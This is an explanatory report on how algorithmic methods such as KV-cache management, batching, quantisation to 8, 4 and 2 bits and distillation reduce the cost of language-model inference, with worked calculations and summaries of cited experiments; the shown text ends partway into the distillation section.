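# Algorithmic efficiency gains in neural network inference and how quickly they reach production systems

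## What it costs to run a model, and what counts as an efficiency gain

Inference means running a trained neural network to produce outputs, while training sets the network's parameters. A developer trains a model once, but every question typed into a chatbot and every step of an automated coding session requires running it again. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) describes the cumulative cost of inference as comparable to the initial cost of training, and in some cases higher.

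The cost of getting a fixed result from a model falls every year. Part of the fall comes from better chips and competition between sellers. The rest comes from algorithmic efficiency, which means improvements in software and model design that produce the same result with less computation on the same hardware. Published estimates of how fast costs fall range from about 2× to more than 10× a year, largely because they measure different things. Understanding those differences requires some knowledge of what a chip does while a model answers.

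### Tokens, prefill and decode

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or parts of words. English text averages about 0.75 words per token, according to *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the storage vendor MinIO. A prompt of 64,000 tokens is therefore roughly as long as a 200-page book.

The model produces its answer one token at a time. Each pass through the network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The number of passes therefore depends on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) points out that, for this reason, two requests with similar wording can require very different amounts of computation.

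Within each layer of the network, an operation called attention relates the newest token to all earlier ones. It uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. These do not change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every pass. With this cache, inference has two phases. In prefill, the network processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In decode, it generates the answer token by token, reading the cache and adding one entry to it each time.

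### Why memory traffic usually limits decoding

To produce one token, a chip has to move the model's weights from memory to its arithmetic units, where it performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) with each weight. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it has 30 billion parameters stored at 16 bits, its weights fill 60 GB. A chip that reads 3 TB per second and performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly an Nvidia H100, needs 20 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.06 milliseconds to perform the token's roughly 60 billion operations. The arithmetic units are therefore idle for 99.7% of the time. *LLaMCAT* (2025), a paper on cache hardware, similarly reports that decoding can use less than 1% of a GPU's computing capacity.

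Batching puts the idle units to work. If the chip processes several users' requests in the same step, it reads the weights once for all of them. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* compares this to putting several passengers on one bus. In the example, some 300 requests can share a step before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil writes the general rule, for short texts on a single chip, as

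step time = max( p·N ÷ B , 2·N·b ÷ C )

where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the chip's operations per second. The two terms are equal at a batch size of b* = p·C ÷ 2B. Below b* the step is memory-bound, and an extra request costs almost nothing. Above it the step is compute-bound, and each extra request lengthens the step.

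N cancels out of the formula for b*, so for a dense model the threshold depends on the chip and the number format, not the model's size. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives a threshold of 240 tokens for Google's TPU v5e chip, and *How fast can an LLM go?* separately calculates 295 for another accelerator. Prefill normally reaches the threshold without any batching, because the chip reads the weights once for all the tokens in a prompt of a few hundred. Decode reaches it only when tokens from 240 or 300 different users are batched together.

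### The KV cache sets a lower ceiling

In practice the batch rarely gets that far, because every request in it brings its own cache. The size of one cache is

KV cache = 2 × bytes per number × head dimension × KV heads × layers × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values, and KV heads are the parallel sets of them that each layer keeps. How To Scale Your Model calculates that an 8,192-token request to Llama 2 13B, an older open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), needs 6.7 GB for keys and values, using 2 bytes, dimension 128, 40 heads and 40 layers. Four such requests take up more memory than the model's 26 GB of weights. Later designs share each key and value among several attention heads. By MinIO's calculation, Llama 3.1 70B needs 20 GiB for a 64,000-token prompt. That is less than half as much per token as Llama 2 13B needs, even though Llama 3.1 70B has over five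 times as many parameters.

The caches cost time as well as space. The chip must read each one in full at every step, and it performs only about one operation per byte that it reads. A larger batch does not help, since it brings more caches along with it. Attention during decode thus stays memory-bound at any batch size, a conclusion that the hardware survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) shares. The fuller formula for a step adds a term to Erdil's:

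step time = b × KV cache ÷ B + max( p·N ÷ B , 2·N·b ÷ C )

Suppose that the 30-billion-parameter model needs 100 kB of cache per token, the value in one of the textbook's exercises, and that each request has 8,192 tokens of context. Each request's cache is then 0.82 GB and adds 0.27 milliseconds to every step. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the 60 GB of weights leave room for about 24 such requests, far short of 300. *FlashAccel* (2026), a paper on flash memory for inference, gives a limit of fewer than eight requests on one H100 for Qwen3-32B, a real model of about this size.

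The textbook's estimates for Llama 2 13B on eight TPU v5e chips show how much throughput depends on cache size. Throughput rises from 201 tokens per second with one request to 788 with 16, when memory is full. Even with unlimited memory, it would reach only 964 with 240 requests. With a cache one-fifth the size, it would reach 4,529 with the same 240 requests. These are theoretical maxima, but cache size matters more now than when Llama 2 was current. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that long, many-turn agent sessions dominate production traffic, with cache hit rates above 95%, meaning that nearly all of each new prompt repeats text the system has already processed.

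Batching also trades speed for lower cost. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports results that the benchmarking consortium MLCommons published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72. With five requests at once, a system of this class generated 804 tokens per second in total and 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it generated 48,929 in total and 32 for each user, and the 90th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to 9.2. A claim that a method makes a model "three times cheaper" therefore means little without the speed at which the operator had to serve it.

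### The cost identity

All of this fits into one line:

cost per task = tokens per task × compute per token × price of compute ÷ utilisation

Compute per token is the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one token, about two for each parameter in use. The price of compute is the price of one operation on a chip running at its peak. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful work. It is below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and because demand is low at some hours. SemiAnalysis defines "billable utilization" as the share of serving capacity that paid traffic uses.

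Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, the example model would cost about 3 cents per million output tokens at full utilisation. Serving a single request uses 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity and costs $11 per million tokens. Serving 24 requests at once, each with 8,192 tokens of context, uses about 5% and costs about 60 cents. The cost of running the same model on the same chip can therefore vary by a factor of several hundred, and much of the work on inference software aims to close that gap.

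| Family of methods | Main term | How it saves |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation: fewer bits per number | Utilisation; sometimes the price of compute | Fewer bytes to read, room for a larger batch; many chips also do low-precision arithmetic faster |
| Distillation: a small model trained to imitate a large one | Compute per token | Fewer parameters |
| Sparsity: skipping part of the weights, experts or attention | Compute per token; utilisation where it cuts cache reads | Fewer operations, sometimes fewer bytes |
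| Speculative decoding: a cheap draft that the full model checks in one pass | Utilisation | Several tokens for one reading of the weights |
| Serving engines: software that runs a model for many users | Utilisation | Larger and fuller batches, less wasted memory |
| Reusing cached prompts; shorter reasoning | Tokens per task | Fewer tokens to process or generate |
| Newer chips | Price of compute | Not an algorithmic gain |

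The savings do not simply multiply, because a method that reduces memory traffic stops helping once arithmetic becomes the limit. On the TPU v5e, storing weights in 8 bits while computing in 16 lowers the critical batch from 240 to 120, so an operator reaches maximum throughput with half as many users, but the maximum does not change. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, need far more simultaneous requests than dense models to get the full benefit of their arithmetic savings. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion parameters per token. According to the technical notes in *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), arithmetic scales with the smaller number, while the weight reads for a large batch scale with the larger one.

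*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) defines algorithmic progress in inference in the usual way, as a reduction in the operations needed for a given task. Read strictly, this definition excludes speculative decoding and better batching, which do not reduce the number of operations. But the paper estimates progress by taking the decline in prices and adjusting for competition and hardware, so its estimate includes gains in utilisation. It makes more sense to measure computation in chip time, so that any method that halves the time a given chip spends on a task counts as a 2× gain.

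Correcting for hardware by counting only operations per second also credits software with some of the gains from better memory. Epoch AI, a research institute cited by Nexithon Technologies, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the inference capacity of an H100 on agent workloads but only 2.5 times the 8-bit operations per second. Memory and the links between chips account for much of the difference. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with 2.6× for raw compute.

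### Same model, same capability, same buyer

"Falling inference cost" can refer to any of three quantities. The first is the cost of running a particular model, with its weights fixed or nearly so, as engineers improve the software around it. The second is the cost of a particular level of capability, whichever model supplies it. By this measure, a small new model that matches a large old one counts as a gain, so advances in training count too. The third is the price a buyer pays, which includes the seller's margin and depends on which model the buyer chooses and how many tokens it uses.

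*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much three measures of price change can differ within one dataset of 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the posted price per token of a given model fell by about 7% a year. The price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, with a wide margin of error (roughly 10% to 59%). All of that decline came from new models that launched at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but this result is weak evidence either way because Zhu had to apply token counts from mid-2026 to earlier months.

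The 7% figure comes from price lists. A seller who halves the cost of running a model can leave its price alone and keep the difference, so posted prices of existing models are a poor measure of how fast serving software improves. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5× to 10× a year, while the cost of running the leading models on the same tests rose 3× to 18× a year, because those models grew and reasoned at greater length. A company that always buys the best model may therefore pay more despite rapid efficiency gains.

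### Converting between rates

Authors also state their rates in different units. If a cost falls by a fraction q each quarter, it falls by a factor of F = 1 ÷ (1 − q)<sup>4</sup> each year. The annual fall is 100 × ln F in log points, a unit economists use, and the cost halves every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln F months.

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 47% per quarter. The cost is therefore 0.53 of the original after one quarter and 0.53<sup>4</sup>, or 0.079, after four. This is a yearly fall by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.079, or about 13. The natural logarithm of that factor is 2.54, so the cost falls 254 log points a year and halves every 3.3 months.

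| Factor per year | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Log points per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× | 12% | 40% | 51 | 16 months |
| 2× | 16% | 50% | 69 | 12 months |
| 3× | 24% | 67% | 110 | 7.6 months |
| 4.7× | 32% | 79% | 154 | 5.4 months |
| 10× | 44% | 90% | 230 | 3.6 months |
| 13× | 47% | 92% | 254 | 3.3 months |

Percentages make fast declines look more alike than they are. A fall of 52% per quarter compounds to a 19× reduction over a year, while a fall of 47% compounds to 13×.

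### Rate and lag

Once measurements use the same units, two questions remain: how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of capability is falling, and how long a published method takes to reach the systems people use.

Several kinds of evidence show how quickly efficiency improves. Controlled experiments measure the savings from a single method under stated conditions, usually on one model and one chip. Benchmarks that engineers repeat on the same hardware over months measure the combined effect of software changes on a fixed model. Price records cover the whole market, but they reflect changes in chips, profit margins and models as well as algorithms, and researchers use statistical decompositions to try to separate these effects. Operators' disclosures come closest to what this report aims to measure, which is how much computation a large live service uses per request, but operators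 choose what to disclose.

Case histories can measure the lag by comparing the date a method was first described publicly with the date of its first documented use in a production system. If a company used the method before disclosing it, this gives only an upper bound on the delay. Case histories also favour successful methods, because a method that nobody adopted has no deployment date. Counting the models and operators that use a method helps with both problems, and also distinguishes the first adopter from the typical one, which may adopt the method years later.

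## Experiments on quantisation

Most experiments on quantisation, the use of fewer bits per number, start from a 16-bit model and measure how much accuracy it loses at 8 or 4 bits, and how much faster or cheaper it becomes. The largest possible saving is simple to calculate, but the loss of accuracy is much harder to predict, and most of the research is about keeping that loss small.

### Rounding to a grid

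With b bits, a number can take at most 2<sup>b</sup> values, so 4 bits allow 16. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces these values evenly. The software first computes a scale from the largest magnitude in a group of numbers:

s = max|x| ÷ (2<sup>b−1</sup> − 1)

It then divides each number by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer:

q = round(x ÷ s)

The method stores the integers q and one copy of s. Multiplying each q by s recovers the original number with an error of at most half of s.

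At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so for the weights 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1 the scale is 0.9 ÷ 7, or 0.129. The weights are stored as the integers 7, −3 and 1 and recovered as 0.90, −0.39 and 0.13. Adding an outlier of 8 to the group raises the scale to 1.14. The outlier is recovered exactly, but the original three weights come back as 1.14, 0 and 0.

Real models contain such outliers, especially among the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* that some are up to 100 times larger than average. Engineers usually divide the numbers into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so that an outlier reduces precision only within its own block.

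Recent chips support two 4-bit formats that work this way. MXFP4, an open standard, gives each block of 32 numbers an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVFP4, from Nvidia, uses blocks of 16 and a more precise 8-bit scale. Including the scales, MXFP4 averages 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 averages 4.5. Both formats use a floating-point grid, whose values are closer together near zero: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

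| Original weight | 4-bit integer | 4-bit integer, with an 8 in the group | MXFP4 | NVFP4 (before rounding the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| −0.4 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

MXFP4 represents the largest weight, 0.9, inaccurately because its scale must be a power of two. The ideal scale would be 0.15, but the standard rule picks 0.125. At that scale 0.9 becomes 7.2, which is above the grid's maximum of 6, so the software clips it to 6 and recovers 0.75. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) suggest using the next larger power of two whenever the scaled maximum reaches 7. The weight would then be recovered as 1.0, which is closer to 0.9. This change improved accuracy in 67% of the fully 4-bit configurations they tested.

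GPTQ and Hadamard rotation also recur in these experiments. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the errors so far. A Hadamard rotation spreads an outlier out by mixing each number into many others. The software rotates both weights and activations, so their product stays the same.

Rotation can improve accuracy in one 4-bit format and reduce it in another. Egiazarian and colleagues found that with simple rounding of both weights and activations, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.8% of its 16-bit score in MXFP4, and 89.3% after rotation. In NVFP4, rotation reduced the figure from 94.7% to 93.8%. NVFP4 uses small blocks with precise scales, so the largest value in each block is already nearly exact, and rotation spreads error onto it. The best method tested, a version of GPTQ adapted to these formats, reached 93.3% in MXFP4 and 96.1% in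 NVFP4. Frumkin and colleagues found the same pattern on average across six models, so a result for "4-bit quantisation" applies only to the format and method tested.

### Weights, activations and the cache

Operators can quantise a model's weights, its activations and its KV cache. Weight-only quantisation reduces the bytes that the chip reads, but the chip converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the arithmetic takes as long as before. Weight-and-activation quantisation puts both inputs in the low-precision format, so it can use the chip's faster low-precision arithmetic. KV cache quantisation shrinks the stored keys and values.

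The 30-billion-parameter example shows what each is worth. At 16 bits, an H100 takes 20 milliseconds to read the weights, and each request with 8,192 tokens of context adds 0.27 milliseconds for its cache. Ignoring the space for scales and the time for conversion, 4-bit storage would change the decoding step as follows:

| Stored in 4 bits | Step with 1 request | Step with 24 requests | Requests that fit in 80 GB |
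|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.3 ms | 26.6 ms | 24 |
| Weights | 5.3 ms | 11.6 ms | 79 |
| KV cache | 20.1 ms | 21.6 ms | 97 |
| Weights and KV cache | 5.1 ms | 6.6 ms | 317 |

Quantising the weights makes a single request nearly 4× faster but makes a batch of 24 only 2.3× faster, because the chip still has to read 24 full-size caches. Quantising the cache barely helps a single user, and its main benefit is that four times as many users fit in memory.

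Quantising the activations as well hardly changes these figures, since reading from memory takes up most of the decoding step. It matters in prefill, where arithmetic limits speed. In the example, an 8,192-token prompt needs about 490 milliseconds of 16-bit arithmetic, excluding attention. Quantising only the weights would not reduce this, because the arithmetic would still be 16-bit. The H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so quantising both weights and activations to 8 bits would cut the time to about 245 milliseconds.

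Operators and developers also differ in when they quantise. Post-training quantisation converts a finished model, sometimes using a small sample of text. It takes little compute, and anyone with the weights can do it. In quantisation-aware training, the developer rounds the numbers during training, usually while keeping a high-precision copy of the weights to update, so the model learns to work with the rounding errors.

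### Accuracy and cost at 8 and 4 bits

*“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 500,000 evaluations to compare three forms of post-training quantisation with the 16-bit originals of Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. With 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, the drop in scores was mostly within the margin of error. With 8-bit integers, scores fell by 1–3% per task on average. With 4-bit integer weights and 16-bit activations, the models scored about as well as with 8-bit integers.

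The 4-bit models kept 99.4% of the original score on an older set of academic tests. On a harder set, the 8B model kept 96.1% and the 405B model 98.9%. Small models also lost more on reasoning tests. A 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept 93.5% of its score with 4-bit weights, while a 32B model kept 99.5%.

Careful tuning accounts for some of these good results. An earlier study found that the 405B model lost 10 points on the harder tests with 8-bit integers, and Kurtić and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.7 points. An operator who uses default settings may get worse results.

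The cheapest format depended on the workload. The table shows the average cost saving compared with 16-bit across seven uses, such as code completion, chat and summarisation. "8-bit" means 8-bit integers on the A6000, an older chip, and 8-bit floating point on the H100.

| Model and chip | 8-bit, one query at a time | 4-bit weights, one query at a time | 8-bit, many queries at once | 4-bit weights, many queries at once |
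|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, A6000 | 1.54× | 2.39× | 1.38× | 1.08× |
| 70B, H100 | 1.84× | 2.11× | 1.77× | 1.55× |
| 405B, H100 | 3.17× | 5.15× | 3.04× | 3.09× |

4-bit weights were always cheapest for one query at a time, when inference is memory-bound. For many queries at once, 8-bit weights and activations generally gave the highest throughput, because arithmetic takes up more of the time and 4-bit weights don't speed it up. The two formats were nearly tied for the 405B model. When users needed fast responses, which keeps batches small, 4-bit weights did better again.

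Some savings exceed the reduction in bytes. The 405B model needed 16 H100s at 16 bits but ran on four with 4-bit weights, which also reduced the time the chips spent communicating. In the 30-billion-parameter example, with weights and cache both stored in 4 bits, a step of 26.6 milliseconds could serve about 207 requests instead of 24, or 8.6 times as many. Reading the 207 caches would take about 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic, still done at 16 bits and taking 0.06 milliseconds per request, would take over 12 milliseconds. Reading the weights would take only 5, so arithmetic now limits the batch.

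Newer chips can directly multiply 4-bit activations, which Kurtić and colleagues did not test. Egiazarian and colleagues measured a speed-up of 3.6× for a single layer on Nvidia's B200, close to the theoretical 4×, but at most 2.2× for the whole of Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy also suffers more, though large models kept up to 98–99% of their 16-bit scores. Frumkin and colleagues recovered most of the loss by keeping activations at 6 bits and weights at 4. On Llama 3.1 8B, this combination matched or exceeded the 16-bit model.

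### The precision scaling law and its critics

In late 2024 there was a good reason to think that these savings would not last. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models and fitted a formula for the damage done by post-training quantisation. They measured it as the increase in loss, the model's average error in predicting text:

increase in loss = C × (D<sup>γ<sub>D</sub></sup> ÷ N<sup>γ<sub>N</sub></sup>) × e<sup>−P ÷ γ</sup>

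D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after quantisation. C and the three γs are fitted constants. Because γ<sub>D</sub> and γ<sub>N</sub> are similar, the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It grows exponentially as P falls, so each doubling of the training data requires the same increase in P to offset it.

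The formula implies that, beyond some point, more training makes the quantised model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggested that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so changing them does more harm. This was worrying because developers train small models for a long time to get good quality from a model that needs little compute to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, against the roughly 20 that minimise training compute for a given quality.

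A second formula covered models trained in low precision from the start. It treats a model with fewer bits as if it had fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e<sup>−P ÷ γ</sup>)<sup>3</sup>

In the fit, the best training precision was about 7–8 bits, and going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times larger to reach the same loss. The fit also implied that an 8-bit model should outperform a 16-bit model with half as many parameters, which reads the same number of bytes at inference.

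Kumar and colleagues experimented only on small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, and measured loss but not performance on tasks. The main challenge to their findings came from Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They quantised hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and found that the damage from quantisation depends mainly on the learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and developers normally reduce it towards the end of training.

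In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, quantisation error rose early in training, then stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens and jumped only when the developers began to lower the learning rate. In a controlled experiment, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained versions of a 160-million-parameter model on about 10 to 100 billion tokens. All had similar quantisation errors after the learning rate had fallen. The researchers also repeated some of Kumar and colleagues' runs with a different learning-rate schedule. The damage from quantisation then grew more slowly with data in one model and stayed stable in another.

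This undermines the prediction that quantisation must get steadily worse as training data grows. Quantisation still does some harm, since almost every finished model has gone through the learning-rate reduction that causes the jump. Keeping the learning rate higher or averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduced the error.

The idea that fewer bits mean fewer effective parameters has lasted better. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a version of it to fit results from quantisation-aware training of models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) suggests that it holds only for some formats. In this simplified mathematical setting, rounding errors always reduce the effective amount of data, but they shrink the effective model only when their size is fixed, as with integers, and not when it is proportional to each number,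 as with floating-point formats. Kumar and colleagues fitted their formulas on integers, so the 7–8-bit optimum may not apply to current 4-bit formats.

Larger training runs now provide more direct evidence. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia reports training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4-bit precision. Its performance stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout training and ended slightly behind on coding. The run used over 800 tokens per parameter, and its results give no sign that a 4-bit model must be several times larger to match an 8-bit one. It is less certain that this holds for the largest models. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares training methods on medium-sized models and leaves larger production runs to future work.

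A developer can also train at higher precision and introduce 4-bit rounding near the end. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this for the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. During the final stage of training, the software rounds the weights to 4 bits and converts them to 8 bits for the calculation. The deployed model uses the 4-bit weights directly. This avoids a sudden conversion after training, which the first formula of Kumar and colleagues describes.

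### Quantising the KV cache

Weights stay the same from one request to the next, so an operator can quantise them carefully in advance. But the software must quantise each new key and value in the cache while the user waits.

Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, engineers from AWS and Red Hat, tested 8-bit caches in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. They report in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* that, for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, each cached token added 54% as much time to a decoding step as it did at 16 bits. Eight-bit decoding became faster once the prompt exceeded about 7,000 tokens. With eight simultaneous requests of about 20,000 input tokens each, throughput rose by only 15%, because reading the cache was just part of the work. After the engineers fixed an accuracy fault in long contexts, reasoning scores fell by at most one or two points.

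The quantisation method matters much more at 4 bits. *BitDecoding-FP4* (Du, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain NVFP4 cache on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. The model's average score fell by 8.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for an 8-bit cache. With the paper's own method, the score fell by less than 0.5 points, even though that method also does the attention arithmetic in 4 bits.

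Attention scores each earlier token by comparing its key with the newest token's query, another list of numbers. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Du and colleagues found three main sources of error:

- **Queries.** Rounding the query caused 60% of the error in the scores. Storing it as the sum of two 4-bit lists, where the second holds what the first missed, reduced its share to 1%.
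- **Probabilities.** In a long text most tokens receive tiny probabilities. The scales of nearly 90% of blocks rounded to zero, so the model ignored those tokens completely. Multiplying the probabilities by 8 before rounding and adjusting the scales prevented most of this.
- **Keys.** A few positions in the keys hold persistent outliers. Subtracting their average, rotating the keys and searching for better scales reduced the damage.

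Quantising to 4 bits shrank the cache for a 200,000-token context in GLM-4.7, a 355-billion-parameter model, from 72 to 20 GiB, a 3.5× reduction. With contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, two smaller models on Nvidia's B300 reached 2.4× to 3.0× the peak throughput they had with a 16-bit cache. Using fewer bits does not always increase speed. TurboQuant, another 4-bit method, looks values up in a codebook and took 94 milliseconds per token in the same tests, compared with 7.7 for the 16-bit cache.

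DeepSeek again uses training to limit the loss. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that learns to use a 4-bit main cache during post-training, which nearly halves storage compared with its predecessor's 8-bit cache. The developers kept a separate cache for the most recent tokens at 8 bits because it was more sensitive. Du and colleagues criticise this approach for not addressing the sources of error. But their 8.5-point loss comes from a model that had never trained with a 4-bit cache, so DeepSeek's loss may be much smaller.

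Some methods use only about 2 bits per number. *D-Quant* (2026) reports an average of 86.5 on a long-context test for Qwen3-8B at 2.26 bits, compared with 87.3 at 16 bits. TurboQuant at a similar size scored 76 with 4,000 tokens of context but only 21 with 128,000, so testing only short prompts would have missed most of the failure.

### Losses that averages hide

Kurtić and colleagues found that quantised models kept at least 98% of their score on the long-context benchmark RULER, but this figure averages over contexts from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) warn in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* that such averages can hide what happens at the longest lengths. They tested five models on 9,700 examples, mostly with long inputs. Eight-bit methods lost less than 1 point on average, while three 4-bit methods lost 1.8, 2.7 and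 6.9 points.

In the worst 4-bit case, which was far from the average, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual search task with a common format called BNB-nf4. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of almost the same size, gained 0.6 points with the same format on the same task. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence of how another will perform. BNB-nf4 also reduced accuracy more outside English, by 14 points in other widely used languages compared with less than 5 in English. BNB-nf4 is an older, weight-only format, so these results do not describe the performance of NVFP4 or a carefully tuned model.

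Even 8-bit quantisation of the KV cache can substantially reduce accuracy. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) reports a difficult long-context test of 100 trials in which a 16-bit cache scored 44%, an 8-bit cache 31% and the paper's 4-bit method 29%. The gap between 16 and 8 bits is unlikely to be chance, since the 8-bit cache did worse on 14 trials and better on only one. A model trained specifically for long contexts stayed within 1.5 points of its 16-bit score when using the 4-bit method at 120,000 tokens. Sometimes most of the error comes from one part of a model. In Qwen2.5-7B, keeping only the first layer's cache at 16 bits reduced the distortion of the model's output probabilities from 3.79 to 0.033, where zero means no change.

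Reasoning models have another way to lose: they can write longer answers. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights, both accuracy and length stayed close to the original. The smallest model did much worse under more aggressive quantisation, as its results on a set of 500 mathematics problems show:

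| Format | Accuracy | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 tokens |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 tokens |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 tokens |

AWQ is a quantisation method that protects the most important weights. Even with the better of the two methods, going from 4-bit to 3-bit weights brought almost no saving for this model and lowered its accuracy. The change cuts the bytes read per token by at most a quarter, but answers were about a third longer, so the bytes read per answer fell by at most about 1% (0.75 × 1.32 = 0.99). Larger models lost less accuracy. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4% of its average accuracy with 3-bit AWQ.

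With 3-bit AWQ, the smallest model reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 139 of its 265 failures, compared with 19 of 72 at 16 bits. Quantisation had the most effect where the model's next-token predictions were already uncertain, and it made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more frequent there. Making 50 such tokens less likely shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average, generally without reducing accuracy.

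Reasoning can break down altogether at 2 bits. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters more often got stuck in loops and failed to finish their reasoning. *ReQAT* (2026) cites substantial losses in reasoning accuracy from quantising weights, activations and cache together to 4 bits after training, and proposes quantisation-aware training as the solution.

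### The remaining headroom

Going from 16 to 4 bits reduces memory traffic by at most 4×, or by 3.8× for MXFP4 and 3.6× for NVFP4 once the scales are included. An operator can make this saving only once, and one that already serves a model at 8 bits can at most halve its traffic by moving to 4. DeepSeek's recent models already have most of that saving because they use 4-bit expert weights and a mostly 4-bit cache. Going from 4 to 2 bits would halve the traffic again, but so far the evidence that this avoids serious losses is better for the cache than for the weights of reasoning models.

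A 4× saving spread over four years amounts to 1.4× a year. Larger batches can raise the gain in throughput above 4×, but they too are a one-time benefit. If inference costs keep falling by 3× or 10× a year for several years, most of the decline must come from something other than quantisation.

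## Experiments on distillation and smaller models

Using a smaller model reduces both the arithmetic for each token and the bytes the chip reads. In the earlier example, moving from 30 billion parameters to 10 billion would cut both to a third. Keeping the larger model's quality is difficult. Developers do this mainly through distillation, which trains a small "student" to imitate a larger "teacher", and by training small models on far more text than usual. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) treats both as ways to make a model perform as if it had more parameters than it does.

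### How a student learns from a teacher

Ordinary training raises the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next in a text. Distillation instead trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 86.7%, Sydney 11.7% and Melbourne 1.6%. The student then learns which wrong answers are more plausible, as well as which answer is correct.

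These probabilities come from scores, z, that the network computes for each token. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how evenly the software spreads the probability:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub> ÷ τ</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub> ÷ τ</sup>

In the example the scores are 4, 2 and 0, and the temperature is 1. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities soften to 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the less likely tokens count for more. The distillation loss compares the two models at the same temperature:

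distillation loss = −τ² × Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(teacher) × ln p<sub>i</sub>(student)

The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Developers often average it with the ordinary training loss. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, got their best students at a temperature of 1 (no softening), and including the ordinary loss made little difference. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, generally found a mixture better. Many of their teachers were weak, and the weakest worked best when they contributed only 20% of the loss.

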